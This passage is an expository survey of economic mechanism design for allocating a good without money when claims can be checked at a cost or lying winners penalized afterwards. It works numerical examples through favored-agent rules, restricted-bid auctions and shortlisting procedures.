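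The argument is shortest with a single agent and a principal who can keep the good. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) works out this case in full. The principal chooses only one guarantee, and because the payoff is linear in that guarantee, the best choice is either 1 or 0. Suppose the good is worth 0.4 to the principal, and the agent has the usual range of values and checking cost. With a guarantee of 1, the agent gets the good unchecked and the principal earns 0.5. With a guarantee of 0, the principal checks the agent if he claims more than 0.48 and otherwise keeps the good, for a payoff of 0.535.

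### A shorter proof of the threshold

In *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) replace the trades between agents with a counting argument. They work only with win probabilities and use Border's 1991 theorem about which win probabilities a principal can deliver. Suppose the principal promises each of two agents a 90 percent chance of winning whenever he is worth more than 0.5. Then an agent worth more than 0.5 would have to win 90 percent of the time, but at least one such agent exists only 75 percent of the time, so the principal can't keep the promise. Border showed that if win probabilities don't fall as values rise, the principal can keep any set of promises that passes this test at every combination of cutoffs.

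For the running example, let the guarantees add up to 0.40. How often can the winner be worth more than x? There are two ceilings:

- 1 − x², because both agents are worth less than x with probability x².
- 1 − 0.4x, because honoring the guarantees means that an agent worth less than x must win at least that often.

The guarantees set the lower ceiling below 0.40, and the supply of good agents sets it above 0.40. A rule with a cutoff of 0.40 reaches the lower ceiling at every x, so no other rule with the same guarantees can deliver a higher average value. That average is the area under the lower ceiling, 0.656. Subtracting 0.08 for checks and adding the refund of 0.032 gives 0.608 again. Erlanson and Kleiner treat negative net values separately, since the principal would rather withhold the good from agents with those values and gives them only their guarantees.

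If each agent has only finitely many possible values, finding the best win probabilities is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimization problem. A greedy procedure solves it. The principal sets the win probability for the highest net value as high as possible, then does the same for the next highest, and continues until honoring the guarantees takes all the remaining chances. The net value at which this happens is the threshold, and an agent whose net value equals it may win with an intermediate probability. Ben-Porath and colleagues avoid such boundary cases by assuming a continuous range of values, which makes the proof more technical.

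Erlanson and Kleiner's argument replaces only the threshold step. The step from a threshold to one favored agent still rests on the linearity argument.

### Honest on average and honest in every case

The proof covers every rule under which honesty is best for each agent on average over the other agents' values. The favored-agent rule keeps agents honest even when they know those values, without leaving the principal worse off.

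Erlanson and Kleiner show that this extends beyond the favored-agent rule. For any rule that makes honesty each agent's best choice on average, another rule makes it the best choice in every case, while giving each agent the same chance of winning and of being checked at each value. In their example, each agent's value is equally likely to be low, middling or high. The table gives agent 2's chance of winning against a low, middling and high agent 1, in that order. The original rule is strange, since agent 2 wins most often when its value is low, but the result covers such rules too.

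| Agent 2's value | Chances under the original rule | Chances after reshuffling | Average under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 1, 0.4 | 0.7, 1, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Middling | 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4 |

To keep agent 2 honest on average, the principal guarantees him a 0.2 chance of getting the resource, and checks and rewards him with probability 0.6, 0 and 0.2 at his three values. To keep him honest in every case under the original rule, the principal must set a separate guarantee for each value of agent 1. These guarantees are agent 2's lowest chances against each of those values, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, which average only 0.1. The principal would therefore have to check him more, with probability 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3.

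The problem is that the value at which agent 2 does worst depends on which type of agent 1 he faces. After the reshuffling, he does worst with a middling value against every type of agent 1. His separate guarantees are now 0.3, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.2, and the extra checks disappear. Such a reshuffling always exists in this model, but it may not exist when checks can be wrong, when an agent's worth depends on what other agents know, or when the principal is deciding something more general than who gets one good.

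### When the principal does not know the distributions

To calculate the threshold, the principal must know how likely each value is. A government that builds one hospital every few decades has little data for this. Bayrak et al. assume that the principal knows only a few facts about the values and wants the highest average payoff it can guarantee under every distribution that fits those facts. They consider only rules that give agents a reason to be honest in every case, because agents may not know the distributions either. An earlier study with finitely many values (Bayrak, Güler and Pınar, 2017) allowed only two candidate distributions to keep the calculations manageable.

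Suppose first that the principal knows only the range of each agent's value. Agent 1's value is between 2 and 8, agent 2's is between 0 and 10, and each costs 1 to check. The principal can guarantee a value of 2 by giving the good to agent 1, and no rule guarantees more. Many rules guarantee just as much, including some with pointless checks on agent 1 when his value is high. Bayrak et al. therefore also require that no other rule do at least as well under every possible distribution and better under some. The rule that favors agent 1 with a threshold of 2 meets this requirement.

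Their proof again uses the fact that a lie is worth the same to everyone who might tell it. It starts with any rival rule that never does worse than this one.

1. When agent 1 is worth 8 and agent 2 at most 3, the favored-agent rule earns 8, the most anyone could. The rival must also give agent 1 the good unchecked.
2. Agent 1 could claim 8 at any value, so he must always win against such an agent 2.
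3. An agent 2 worth at most 3 therefore always loses, and would imitate any higher claim that won unchecked. So the rival must check agent 2 whenever he wins.
4. When agent 2 is worth more than 3 and agent 1 only 2, the rival can match the favored-agent rule only by checking agent 2 and giving him the good. Agent 1 then loses, so the rival must check him if he wins against the same agent 2 at a higher value.

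The rival now has no room left to earn more in any case.

If the principal also has bounds on each agent's average value, it should favor the agent whose average has the highest lower bound, and it can be sure of earning at least that bound on average. The threshold rises to the highest value the favored agent could have. Suppose agent 1 is worth between 1 and 6 and averages at least 4, agent 2 is worth between 0 and 10 and averages at least 3, and a check costs 2. The agents might be worth 6 and 7.5 half the time, and 2 and 0 the other half. With a threshold of 4, the principal would then pass over agent 1 when he is worth 6, and earn 3.75 on average. With a threshold of 6, it is sure to earn at least 4 on average.

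This danger comes from correlation, because agent 2 makes high claims when agent 1's value is also high. If the principal knows that the values are independent, the threshold drops to the lower bound on the favored agent's average value, which is 4 here. The principal's guaranteed payoff stays the same.

The table applies these results to the running example, assuming the principal knows that each average is between 0.5 and 0.6. The last column shows what the principal earns if the values are in fact independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

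| What the principal knows | Threshold | Payoff it can be sure of | Payoff in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full distributions | 0.32 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| Only the ranges | 0 | 0 | 0.593 |
| Ranges and bounds on the averages | 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| The same, and that values are independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.601 |

If the principal knows that the values are independent, it loses almost nothing here by not knowing their exact distribution. If it fears that they are correlated, it gives the good to agent 1 without listening to anyone, since no net claim can reach 1. The principal gives up a lot to protect itself this way, but the worry is realistic. Bayrak et al. expect correlation to be common in practice, because the same trends and disruptions affect many startups at once.

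They also simulated two agents and compared their rules with one tailored to the principal's best guess about the distributions. When the guess was right, the rule for independent values did almost as well as the tailored rule, and when the guess was slightly wrong, it did better. But it did worse than the more cautious rule for correlated values when more than about a quarter of the true distribution came from one in which both agents were strong or weak together. This is one invented example, so the exact threshold has little general meaning.

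Despite all of this, the rule still has one favored agent and one threshold, and the agent with the highest net value still wins if another agent's net value exceeds the threshold. But the original formula for t* no longer holds, and checking costs no longer affect who is favored or where the threshold lies. An agent can therefore no longer become the favored one by making himself hard to check.

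### When the agents are unsure of their own value

An agent may not know how good his project is. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this changes nothing if the principal knows how the agents' estimates are distributed, since it can treat each agent's best estimate as his value. Chen and colleagues study the case where the principal knows only each agent's average value, and not how much more the agents have learned.

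In the worst case the agents have learned nothing, so their claims are worthless. The principal then can't earn more than the highest agent's average or the value of keeping the good, whichever is larger. It can secure that amount without checking anyone, by giving the good to the agent with the highest average or by keeping it if that is worth more.

With a single agent, this means replacing the threshold t* − c with his average value. In the running example, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.5, which matters only if the principal values the good between those two numbers. If the principal values it at 0.4, the cautious principal gives it away unchecked and earns 0.5. If the agent knew his value exactly, the principal would earn 0.535 by checking high claims.

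With several agents, the cautious principal ignores their claims. The tie-breaker of Bayrak et al. is useful here. If the principal knows that the estimates are independent, it can let other agents compete above a threshold of 0.5 and still guarantee itself 0.5, and it earns 0.601 if the agents are well informed. Ignoring claims also leaves agents with no reason to lie. Chen and colleagues note that giving the good to the agent with the highest average therefore remains the best cautious choice even when the principal can punish liars only lightly.

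## Checking the winner afterwards when penalties are limited

Often the principal can't check a claim until after it has made its choice. A funder learns what a project was worth when it is finished, and an employer learns how good a new hire is after some months on the job. By then, a winner who lied has already enjoyed part of the benefit. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk found the best rule for this situation in *Optimal Allocation with Ex Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (2017).

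In their model, the principal learns the winner's value after the award, at no cost. If the winner lied, the principal can destroy a share d of his benefit, which we will call the *penalty share*. (They write c for this share, but we use c for the checking cost.) The agents' values are independent and have the same distribution. The principal gains nothing from the penalty itself and uses it only to deter lying. The best penalty policy is therefore to take the full share d from every winner who lied and nothing from an honest one.

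The share d may be less than 1 for many reasons. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention a worker who draws his salary until his probation ends, and one who is fired at once but may win his benefits back in court. An employer who cannot fire a worker may only be able to give him unpleasant assignments or a windowless office. The share d can also represent the probability that the principal discovers the lie.

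### Why the highest claim still cannot win

A penalty of 75 percent may not be severe enough to keep people honest. Suppose the two agents of the running example have values anywhere between 0 and 1, and the principal gives the good to the agent with the higher claim and destroys 75 percent of a liar's benefit.

An honest agent worth 0.1 wins 10 percent of the time. If he claims 1, he wins almost always and keeps a quarter of the benefit, so he does better by lying. The same is true of every agent worth less than 0.25. But once all of those agents claim 1, an honest agent worth 0.4 can no longer beat them, so he does better by claiming 1 too. At this second step, every agent worth less than 0.47 lies. The cutoff then rises to 0.66, 0.83 and 0.97, and at the next step every agent claims 1. The principal again gets only 0.5, the value of a coin flip, although it now punishes every winner.

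Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that this is the only equilibrium of the highest-claim rule for any penalty share below 1. Some agents always have so little chance of winning honestly that even a small part of the prize is worth lying for, and their lies reduce the chances of the agents above them.

### One condition with two consequences

An agent with value t who reports it honestly wins with probability p(t) and keeps the whole benefit. If he claims s instead, he wins with probability p(s) but keeps only the share 1 − d. So honesty is his best choice if p(t) ≥ (1 − d) · p(s) for every false claim s. How much he wants the good doesn't matter, because it multiplies both sides.

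The most tempting lie is the claim that wins most often. Under the best rule this is the highest claim, since the principal wants better agents to win more. So the whole problem of honesty comes down to

p(t) ≥ (1 − d) · p(highest value), for every t.

With d = 0.75, every agent must win at least a quarter as often as the best possible agent.

The condition has the same form as the one for checks before the award, p(t′) ≥ p(t) − q(t), with q(t) equal to d · p(t). A limited penalty therefore deters lies as effectively as a check before the award that catches a lying winner with probability d. However, a principal who checks beforehand can check the claims that worry it most more often, whereas here d is fixed.

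Weak agents must therefore have a real chance of winning, even those who would do harm. Suppose agents' values to the principal are spread evenly from −2 to 1, so the average is −0.5, and keeping the good is worth 0. The principal would like to turn away every agent with a negative value, but then those agents would all claim to have positive values. If d is 0.9 and there are at least six agents, the best rule gives the principal an average value of 0.28, and about 21 percent of the awards go to agents who do harm. If d is 0.75 or less, the principal can't do better than keeping the good.

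The principal may also want to limit how often the best agents win. Every increase in their chances makes lying more tempting, so the principal must increase the worst agents' chances too.

### Two agents and a restricted range of bids

For a small number of agents, the best rule is what Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk call a *restricted-bid auction*, although nobody pays anything. With two agents and d = 0.75, it works as follows:

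1. Each agent names a number between 0.444 and 0.778. An agent whose value lies in this range names his value. A weaker agent names 0.444 and a stronger one names 0.778.
2. The principal gives the good to the agent with the higher number and breaks ties at random.
3. When the principal learns the winner's value, it penalizes him if he named a number that was above both his value and 0.444.

An agent worth 0.1 who names 0.444 has not lied, because that is the lowest number the rules allow. He wins only if his rival is also worth less than 0.444, and then only half the time, so his chance is 22.2 percent. If he names 0.778, he beats every rival worth less than that and half of the others, so he wins 88.9 percent of the time. But he then keeps only a quarter of the benefit, which is worth the same to him as a 22.2 percent chance of all of it, so he gains nothing by lying. An agent worth 0.6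 already wins 60 percent of the time and would lose a lot by lying.

Smaller lies don't help either. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the exaggeration, so an agent who is willing to lie might as well report 0.778.

The principal earns 0.650 on average. It would earn 0.667 if it could see both values and 0.5 if it picked at random, so the penalty recovers 90 percent of what the principal could gain from knowing the agents' values.

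The two limits come from two equations. Call the lowest bid L and the highest H. An agent who bids L wins with probability L/2, and one who bids H wins with probability (1 + H)/2. To keep the weak agents just honest, the principal sets

L = (1 − d) · (1 + H).

The other equation balances the mistakes at the two ends. If the principal lets the strongest agents win slightly more often, they take wins from agents worth about H, and the gain depends on how far their values exceed H. The weakest agents must then win more often as well, by 1 − d times as much. They take wins from agents worth about L, and the loss depends on how far their values fall short of L. At the best pair of limits,

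(1 − d) · E max(L − t, 0) = E max(t − H, 0).

With values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and d = 0.75, this becomes H = 1 − L/2. Solving the two equations gives L = 4/9 and H = 7/9.

With only two agents, as in this example, the principal could do almost as well without an upper limit. If bids could run up to 1, it would have to raise the lowest bid to 0.5 and would earn 0.646. But without the limit, the principal would earn less as the number of agents grew. More competition makes an honest weak agent less likely to win, so the lowest bid would have to rise to compensate. With three agents, the lowest bid would have to be 0.866 and the principal would earn 0.609. With four, the lowest bid would have to be 1, which would turn the rule into a lottery worth 0.5.

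As under the favored-agent rule, weak agents are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, but the indifference is easier to remove here. If the principal raises the lowest bid from 0.444 to 0.46, an honest weak agent wins 23 percent of the time, which makes honesty strictly better than lying, and the principal's payoff falls by less than 0.002.

### What a third agent changes

Suppose a third agent joins and the principal keeps the limits at 0.444 and 0.778. An agent who makes the highest bid now wins 79 percent of the time. An agent who makes the lowest bid wins only if both rivals also make it, and then only a third of the time, so his chance falls to 6.6 percent. The ratio between the two chances rises from four to twelve, so every weak agent would lie.

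With fixed limits, this ratio grows exponentially in the number of agents. The principal can lower it by moving the two limits closer together or by sometimes giving the good to an agent who did not make the highest bid. According to the 2016 draft, the principal prefers to move the limits for as long as it can, because it still wants higher bids to win. Once the limits meet, there is no middle range left, and if the ratio is still too high, the principal must sometimes let a low claim beat a high one. In the running example, the limits meet once there are three agents.

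### The payoff ceiling

We can work out how much the principal can earn with any number of agents by treating the allocation as a lottery. The principal decides how many tickets to give an agent for each value, and each agent's chance of winning is proportional to his number of tickets. If the most any agent can get is one ticket, then every agent must get at least 1 − d of a ticket for all of them to report honestly.

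The principal's payoff is then the average value of the agents, weighted by their tickets. Giving more tickets to an agent whose value is above this average raises the average, and giving more to an agent below it lowers the average. So the principal should give a full ticket to every agent worth more than the payoff it expects, and the minimum to everyone else. The best threshold is therefore equal to the payoff itself. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk call this number z*, and it solves

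(1 − d) · E max(z* − t, 0) = E max(t − z*, 0).

This is the equation for the two bid limits with L and H merged into one number.

No rule can earn more than z*, because under every honest rule the agents' chances stay within the same ratio. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation has a short solution:

z* = 1 / (1 + √(1 − d)).

With d = 0.75, z* is 2/3, or 0.667. Agents worth more than that get a full ticket, and the others get a quarter of one. A third of the agents are above the threshold and hold two thirds of the tickets, so the winner comes from this group two thirds of the time, with an average value of 0.833. The rest of the time, the winner comes from the lower group, with an average value of 0.333. The overall average is 0.667, which equals z*, as it should.

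To reach this ceiling, the principal needs the winner to be worth more than 0.667 two thirds of the time. With two agents, at least one is worth more than 0.667 only 56 percent of the time, so the principal cannot reach the ceiling. With three agents the figure is 70 percent, which is enough by Border's theorem, the theorem used in the proof for checks before the award.

| Penalty share d | Ceiling z* | Agents needed to reach it | Payoff with that many agents if the principal could see all values |
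|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.586 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 | 3 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | 6 | 0.857 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 26 | 0.963 |

The number of agents needed depends on the distribution of values, but Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also give a bound that holds for any distribution. The principal can reach the ceiling with n agents if a caught liar keeps at least 1/n of his benefit. For d = 0.99, the bound is 100 agents, although 26 are enough in this example.

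### The shortlist

With enough agents to reach the ceiling, the principal can use what Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk call a *binary shortlisting procedure*:

1. Each agent says only whether his value is above or below z*.
2. The principal shortlists everyone who says "above". It also shortlists each agent who says "below" with a small probability, decided by chance.
3. It picks the winner at random from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, it picks at random from all the agents.
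4. When it learns the winner's value, it penalizes him if he said "above" and is in fact below.

With three agents and d = 0.75, the principal gives an agent who says "below" a 0.073 probability of being shortlisted. An agent above the threshold then wins two thirds of the time. An agent below it wins one sixth of the time, mostly because the shortlist is empty in 24 percent of cases. The ratio is exactly four, as required for agents to report honestly.

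As more agents join, the shortlist is less often empty, so weak agents have less chance to win that way. The principal makes up for this by shortlisting them more often, 18 percent of the time with four agents and 25 percent with ten. In a very large pool, this probability approaches 1 − d.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk suggest a simpler way to get the same result, in which the principal excludes some agents at random and then chooses among the rest. In the example with three agents, the principal could discard one application unread a quarter of the time. It would then pick at random among the remaining agents who say "above", or among all the remaining agents if none do. Every agent then has the same chance of winning as under the shortlist. Discarding applications makes honesty more attractive to weak agents because it leaves them with fewer strong rivals.

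### Why more agents stop helping

In the running example, the principal earns 0.667 with any number of agents from three up. The best of a hundred agents is worth 0.99 on average, but the principal cannot take advantage of this. If it tried to pick out the best agent, the other 99 would have almost no chance of winning honestly, so they would all claim to be the best.

In an auction with money, by contrast, a seller facing bidders with independent values always gains from another bidder, though each adds less than the last. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk conclude in a 2014 draft, *Mechanism Design with Ex-post Verification and Limited Punishments*, that the value of competition is limited. The principal's gains from more agents become small even before the ceiling. With d = 0.99, ten agents bring the principal 0.890, and the next sixteen add less than 0.02.

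More agents also make the rule less selective at the top. With two agents, the principal treats everyone worth more than 0.778 alike, and with three, everyone worth more than 0.667. The principal still earns more with three because the top group is more likely to include at least one of them.

The limit matters most when nearly all the value lies in a few exceptional cases. Suppose 1 percent of applicants are worth 100 to a funder and the rest are worth between 0 and 1. With d = 0.75, an exceptional applicant can win at most four times as often as an ordinary one. So the funder picks an exceptional applicant no more than 3.9 percent of the time, and its expected payoff can't exceed 4.36. Four applicants are enough to reach this ceiling. With a thousand applicants, about ten would be exceptional, but the funder would still choose an ordinary one about 96 percent of the time. If it could check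 one claim before the award, it would find one of the ten almost every time.

### How this differs from checking before the award

Both kinds of rule involve *pooling*, which means treating a range of different values alike. The favored-agent rule pools only values below its threshold, where an agent's value has no effect on his chances. Above the threshold, the agent with the highest net value always wins. Ben-Porath and colleagues' model puts no limit on how often the best agents can win, because the principal checks every high claim from an agent who is about to win, and a liar gets nothing.

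With limited penalties there is pooling at the top as well, and the pooling at the bottom has a different cause than when the principal checks beforehand. A principal who checks beforehand could separate the weak agents, but choosing better among them isn't worth the cost of a check. If the principal can only penalize afterwards, it pools them because each must have some minimum chance of winning, and it loses least by giving them all the same low chance.

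Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, point out that the difference comes from how much the principal can still take away, not from the timing of the check. Before the award, the principal can withhold the whole good from a liar, but afterwards the liar has already had some use of it. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk likewise note that the two models would be equivalent if the principal in theirs could always recover the entire good and had to pay for its checks.

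The table compares the principal's payoff in the running example under the two kinds of checking. Checks before the award cost 0.08 each, and checks after the award are free.

| Number of agents | Check before the award, cost 0.08 | Check afterwards, d = 0.75 | Check afterwards, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.676 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.754 | 0.667 | 0.830 |
| 10 | 0.829 | 0.667 | 0.890 |
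| 100 | 0.910 | 0.667 | 0.909 |

A free check afterwards with a penalty of 75 percent is better than paying 0.08 to check beforehand when there are two agents, but worse when there are three or more. With a penalty of 99 percent, the free check remains better for much larger numbers of agents, though it is slightly worse with a hundred. A principal that expects many applicants should therefore be willing to pay for a way to verify claims before it allocates the resource, even when it will later learn the truth for free.

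### Grants, jobs and discarded applications

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk have in mind a development agency that chooses a partner to deliver aid after a disaster. The agency can review the work afterwards and bar the partner from future grants (*debarment*). In their examples, the U.S. Agency for International Development debarred a vendor that made about $106,000 by tampering with the contents of more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria, and suspended two contractors that had built houses in Haiti with substandard materials. These cases show that such penalties exist and come after the harm. But the offense in both was bad delivery, and the examples don't show whether the firms had exaggerated their abilities in order to win the work.

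Their other examples are a college that can withdraw the rest of a scholarship from a student who does poorly, and a firm that can dismiss a new employee. In an even earlier draft, *Mechanism Design with Ex-post Verification and No Transfers* (2014), Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also discuss a company that assigns office space to one of its departments, and a search engine that can lower the future ranking of websites that misdescribe their content.

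They also see signs of the optimal rules in practice. A grant agency may sort applications into "highly competitive", "competitive" and "non-competitive", set aside some money for each group, and choose at random within the groups. A college may enter every student who missed a merit scholarship into a lottery for a different kind of scholarship. Vague or irrelevant criteria can also make the choice effectively random, as long as applicants can't predict them and they are unrelated to merit. Many stories on job forums describe personnel departments that discard every fifth application, or split the pile in two and throw away one half at random.

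The evidence here is thin, because an employer may throw away half the pile just to save reading time. The earlier draft also lists other reasons economists have found for limiting the number of competitors. For instance, a contestant in a research competition may invest less in his project if he has too many rivals. Discarding applications also keeps applicants honest only if they know about it, since an applicant who believes that the firm reads everything and hires the best will exaggerate anyway.

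Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk assume that the principal can destroy a fixed share of the winner's benefit. Dai and colleagues study a planner that has no such power but repeatedly allocates a resource to the same agents, as a food bank does. The planner can pay to audit a winner after the award but can't take the resource back, so it can punish a liar only by treating him worse in future rounds. It also doesn't know the distributions of the agents' values and has to learn them from reports that the agents may have distorted.

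The rule adjusts the frequency of audits over time. The total loss compared with always choosing the best agent stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of rounds, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. So if the same agents return for enough rounds, the principal can do nearly as well per round as if it could see all values. A principal that will never deal with the winner again has to rely on a one-time penalty, and a penalty of 99 percent comes that close only when there are few agents. In the running example with 26 agents, the principal earns 0.909 with this penalty, compared with 0.963 if it could see all values.

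### When the penalty hurts some agents more than others

A penalty rarely costs every liar the same share of his benefit. Losing a job is worse for someone who has no other offers. Let h(t) be the share that an agent with value t keeps after the principal has caught and penalized him. The condition for honesty becomes

p(t) ≥ h(t) · p(highest value).

The principal must now give weak agents different chances of winning. Those who would keep more of the benefit after a lie need a better chance of winning when they tell the truth.

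In an appendix to the 2017 paper, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk solve this case assuming that h(t) never falls as t rises. They find this natural because agents who are worth more to the principal probably also have better options elsewhere, and so have less to lose. The principal still caps the strongest agents' chances of winning and gives the weak ones just enough of a chance to keep them from lying.

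The first 2014 draft mentioned above has an example that doesn't need this assumption. Values are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the penalty for a lie is a fixed 1/3, whatever the winner gains from the good. The table shows three possible gains. The payoff ceilings come from solving the equation in the draft. The principal would earn 0.5 by picking at random.

| What the winner gains from the good | Share the weakest agent keeps after a lie | Share the strongest agent keeps after a lie | Payoff ceiling |
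|---|---|---|---|
| t, his value to the principal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.568 |
| 0.5, whatever his value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.545 |
| 1 − t, so weak agents gain most | 0.50 | 0 | 0.534 |

The principal does best when weak agents, those worth little to it, also gain little from winning, because a fixed penalty then takes most or all of what they could get by lying. It does worst when the weak agents want the good most. In that case, an agent worth 1/3 keeps half his benefit after the penalty for lying, and an agent worth 1/2 keeps only a third. To keep them both honest, the principal has to let the weaker one win more often.

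## Costly checks combined with limited punishments

A funder who audits a finished project must pay for the audit, and the researcher has already spent part of the grant. Neither of the two models so far fits this case. Under the favored-agent rule, checks cost money, but a caught liar gets nothing. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk let a caught liar keep part of his gain, but their checks are free. *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li, 2017) combines the two models, so that a check costs c and a caught liar loses only the penalty share d of his benefit.

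Let q(t) again be the chance that an agent who claims t both wins and undergoes a check. Honesty is then the best choice if

p(t′) ≥ p(t) − d · q(t).

The principal can deter exaggeration in two ways. It can check high claims more often, which costs money. Or it can pool agents, so that weak ones win more often or strong ones less often, which sends the good to worse agents.

Let φ again be an agent's guarantee, his lowest win probability at any value. The lowest checking probability that keeps everyone honest is q(t) = (p(t) − φ)/d. With d = 0.75, the principal needs four checks to deter what three would deter if a liar lost everything. Weaker punishment thus has the same effect as raising the checking cost from c to c/d, the *effective checking cost*. In the running example, this raises the cost from 0.08 to 0.107.

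Even if the principal checks every winner, no claim may win more than φ/(1 − d) of the time, the limit from the previous section, and only pooling helps beyond that point.

### When one threshold is enough

Li starts with identical agents and a principal who treats them alike. The simplest rule has one threshold, t*. If every claim is below t*, the principal picks an agent at random and checks nobody. Otherwise the agent with the highest claim wins, and the principal checks that agent with a probability that rises with the claim. The threshold comes from the favored-agent formula, with c/d in place of c.

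This rule works as long as the guarantee is at least 1 − d, because an agent with the highest possible value always wins. With n agents, the condition is

F(t*)^(n − 1) / n ≥ 1 − d.

Suppose d is 0.9 in the running example, so t* is 0.42. A weak agent wins if his rival is also below 0.42 and he wins the coin toss, which happens 21 percent of the time. If he claimed 1 and the principal always checked, he would keep only 10 percent of the benefit. This is less than he expects from reporting honestly, so the principal needs to check only 88 percent of claims of 1.

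With a third agent, a weak agent's chance of getting the resource by reporting honestly drops to 6 percent. He could keep a 10 percent chance by lying, so checking every high claim no longer stops him.

### The second threshold

The principal then has to pool agents at the top as well. It treats all claims above an upper threshold H alike, picks a winner among them at random, and always checks him. Between the lower threshold L and H, the highest claim wins and the principal sometimes checks it. Below L, it picks at random without a check. The best thresholds satisfy

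(1 − d) · [E max(L − t, 0) − c/d] = E max(t − H, 0),

together with the requirement that the top claims win exactly 1/(1 − d) times as often as the bottom ones.

Lowering L a little improves the choice among weak agents, and the first term in the brackets measures this gain. But it also makes weak agents more eager to lie. The principal must then run more checks, whose cost enters through c/d, and must pool more strong agents, which is the loss on the right.

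Both earlier models are special cases of this equation. If checks are free, c/d disappears and the equation becomes the one for the restricted-bid auction. If a caught liar loses everything, no pooling at the top is needed, so the right side is zero. L is then the value at which the average shortfall equals c, which is the definition of t* in the favored-agent rule.

For two agents with d = 0.75 and c = 0.08, the equations give L = 0.483 and H = 0.930. The principal checks a claim 69 percent of the time and earns 0.593. It would earn 0.650 if checks were free, and 0.608 if they still cost 0.08 but a liar lost everything.

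With enough agents, the two thresholds are equal and the best rule is the shortlist from the previous section, except that the principal pays to check any winner who claimed to be above the threshold. Adding more agents then no longer raises the principal's payoff. The table shows when each rule becomes the best one in the running example, according to Li's conditions.

| Penalty share d | One threshold | Two thresholds | Shortlist | Payoff ceiling |
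|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Never | 2 agents | 3 or more | 0.616 |
| 0.90 | 2 agents | 3 to 5 | 6 or more | 0.700 |
| 0.99 | 2 to 4 agents | 5 to 26 | 27 or more | 0.837 |
| 1 | Any number | Never | Never | 0.920, never quite reached |

The last two rows differ more than I expected. With a hundred agents, the principal earns 0.910 if a liar who is checked loses everything, but 0.837 if the liar keeps 1 percent.

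### Agents, costs and punishments

As with free checks, each new rival makes lying more tempting for weak agents. Li contrasts this with a standard auction, where the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders. Bidders in such an auction are tempted only to shade their bids slightly, and more competition hardly changes the difference between two neighboring bids. An organization that allocates without prices should therefore change its rule as it grows.

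More expensive checks make pooling at the top less necessary. The principal responds by pooling more agents at the bottom, where it makes no checks. Those agents then win more often and have less reason to lie. With d = 0.99, one threshold is enough for up to four agents when a check costs 0.08, and for up to ten when it costs 0.3.

A weaker punishment has two opposing effects on pooling at the top. It lowers the limit on how often strong agents can win, which calls for more pooling, but it also raises the effective checking cost, which calls for less. Li gives an example with eight agents, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a checking cost of 0.4. Solving it shows no pooling at the top when d is 0.93. At 0.88 the principal pools all agents with values above 0.960, and at 0.82 only those above 0.988. When checks are free, by contrast, a weaker punishment always means more pooling at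 the top.

If the best possible agent's value minus c/d is no more than the average agent's value, the principal should just hold a lottery. In the running example, this happens when d is 0.16 or less.

### Favoring some agents over others

Weak punishments also limit favoritism. Under the original favored-agent rule, agent 2 never wins with a low value. If a caught liar keeps 10 percent, a low-value agent 2 would always lie under that rule. He must therefore win at least 10 percent of the time, even with a worthless project. For two identical agents and d = 0.9, the principal can guarantee agent 1 at most 32 percent. Once d falls to about 0.77, the principal can no longer favor one agent and must give both equal guarantees.

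When agents differ in advance, Li shows that the principal should rank them by t − c/d, using each agent's own cost and penalty share. All agents share one lower threshold, but each may have his own upper threshold. Finding the best thresholds is hard because the principal would have to consider every way agents might share upper thresholds. Li solves only some special cases, in which two groups have different distributions of values but the same costs and penalties.

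Suppose one group is better than the other, meaning that high values are more common in it. With few agents, the principal favors the better group and gives weak agents in the other group just enough chance to keep them honest. If there are many agents and the groups differ enough, the principal should ignore the worse group entirely.

This can make strong agents better off when another strong agent joins. In Li's example, a check costs 0.2 and d is 0.9. There are two ordinary agents, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each strong agent's value is distributed like the higher of two ordinary agents' values. With two strong agents, a strong agent with a low value wins 17.7 percent of the time. When a third joins, the principal drops both ordinary agents, and that chance rises to 19.4 percent. A strong agent is at least as likely to win as before, whatever its value.

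The other case concerns risk. Under the favored-agent rule, the principal prefers less risky agents and ignores how good an agent might be at his best. Li finds that this preference reverses when there are many agents. In one example, a safe agent is worth between 0.5 and 1.5, and risky agents are worth between 0 and 2 with the same average. The principal favors the safe agent when there are five risky ones, but with nine it chooses only among the risky ones. Once the principal pools agents at the top, members of the favored group also win more often at the top, so the principal wants to favor a group with more exceptional members.

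### Fines on top of losing the good

Sometimes the principal can take more from a liar than he gained. Ben-Porath and colleagues extend their model to this case under the assumption that the good is worth 1 to every agent. A caught liar loses the good and also pays a fine F, so the condition for honesty becomes

p(t′) ≥ p(t) − (1 + F) · q(t).

This is Li's condition with 1 + F in place of d. The best rule still has a favored agent and a threshold, but the effective checking cost is c/(1 + F). The principal checks with probability 1/(1 + F) in the cases where it previously checked for certain.

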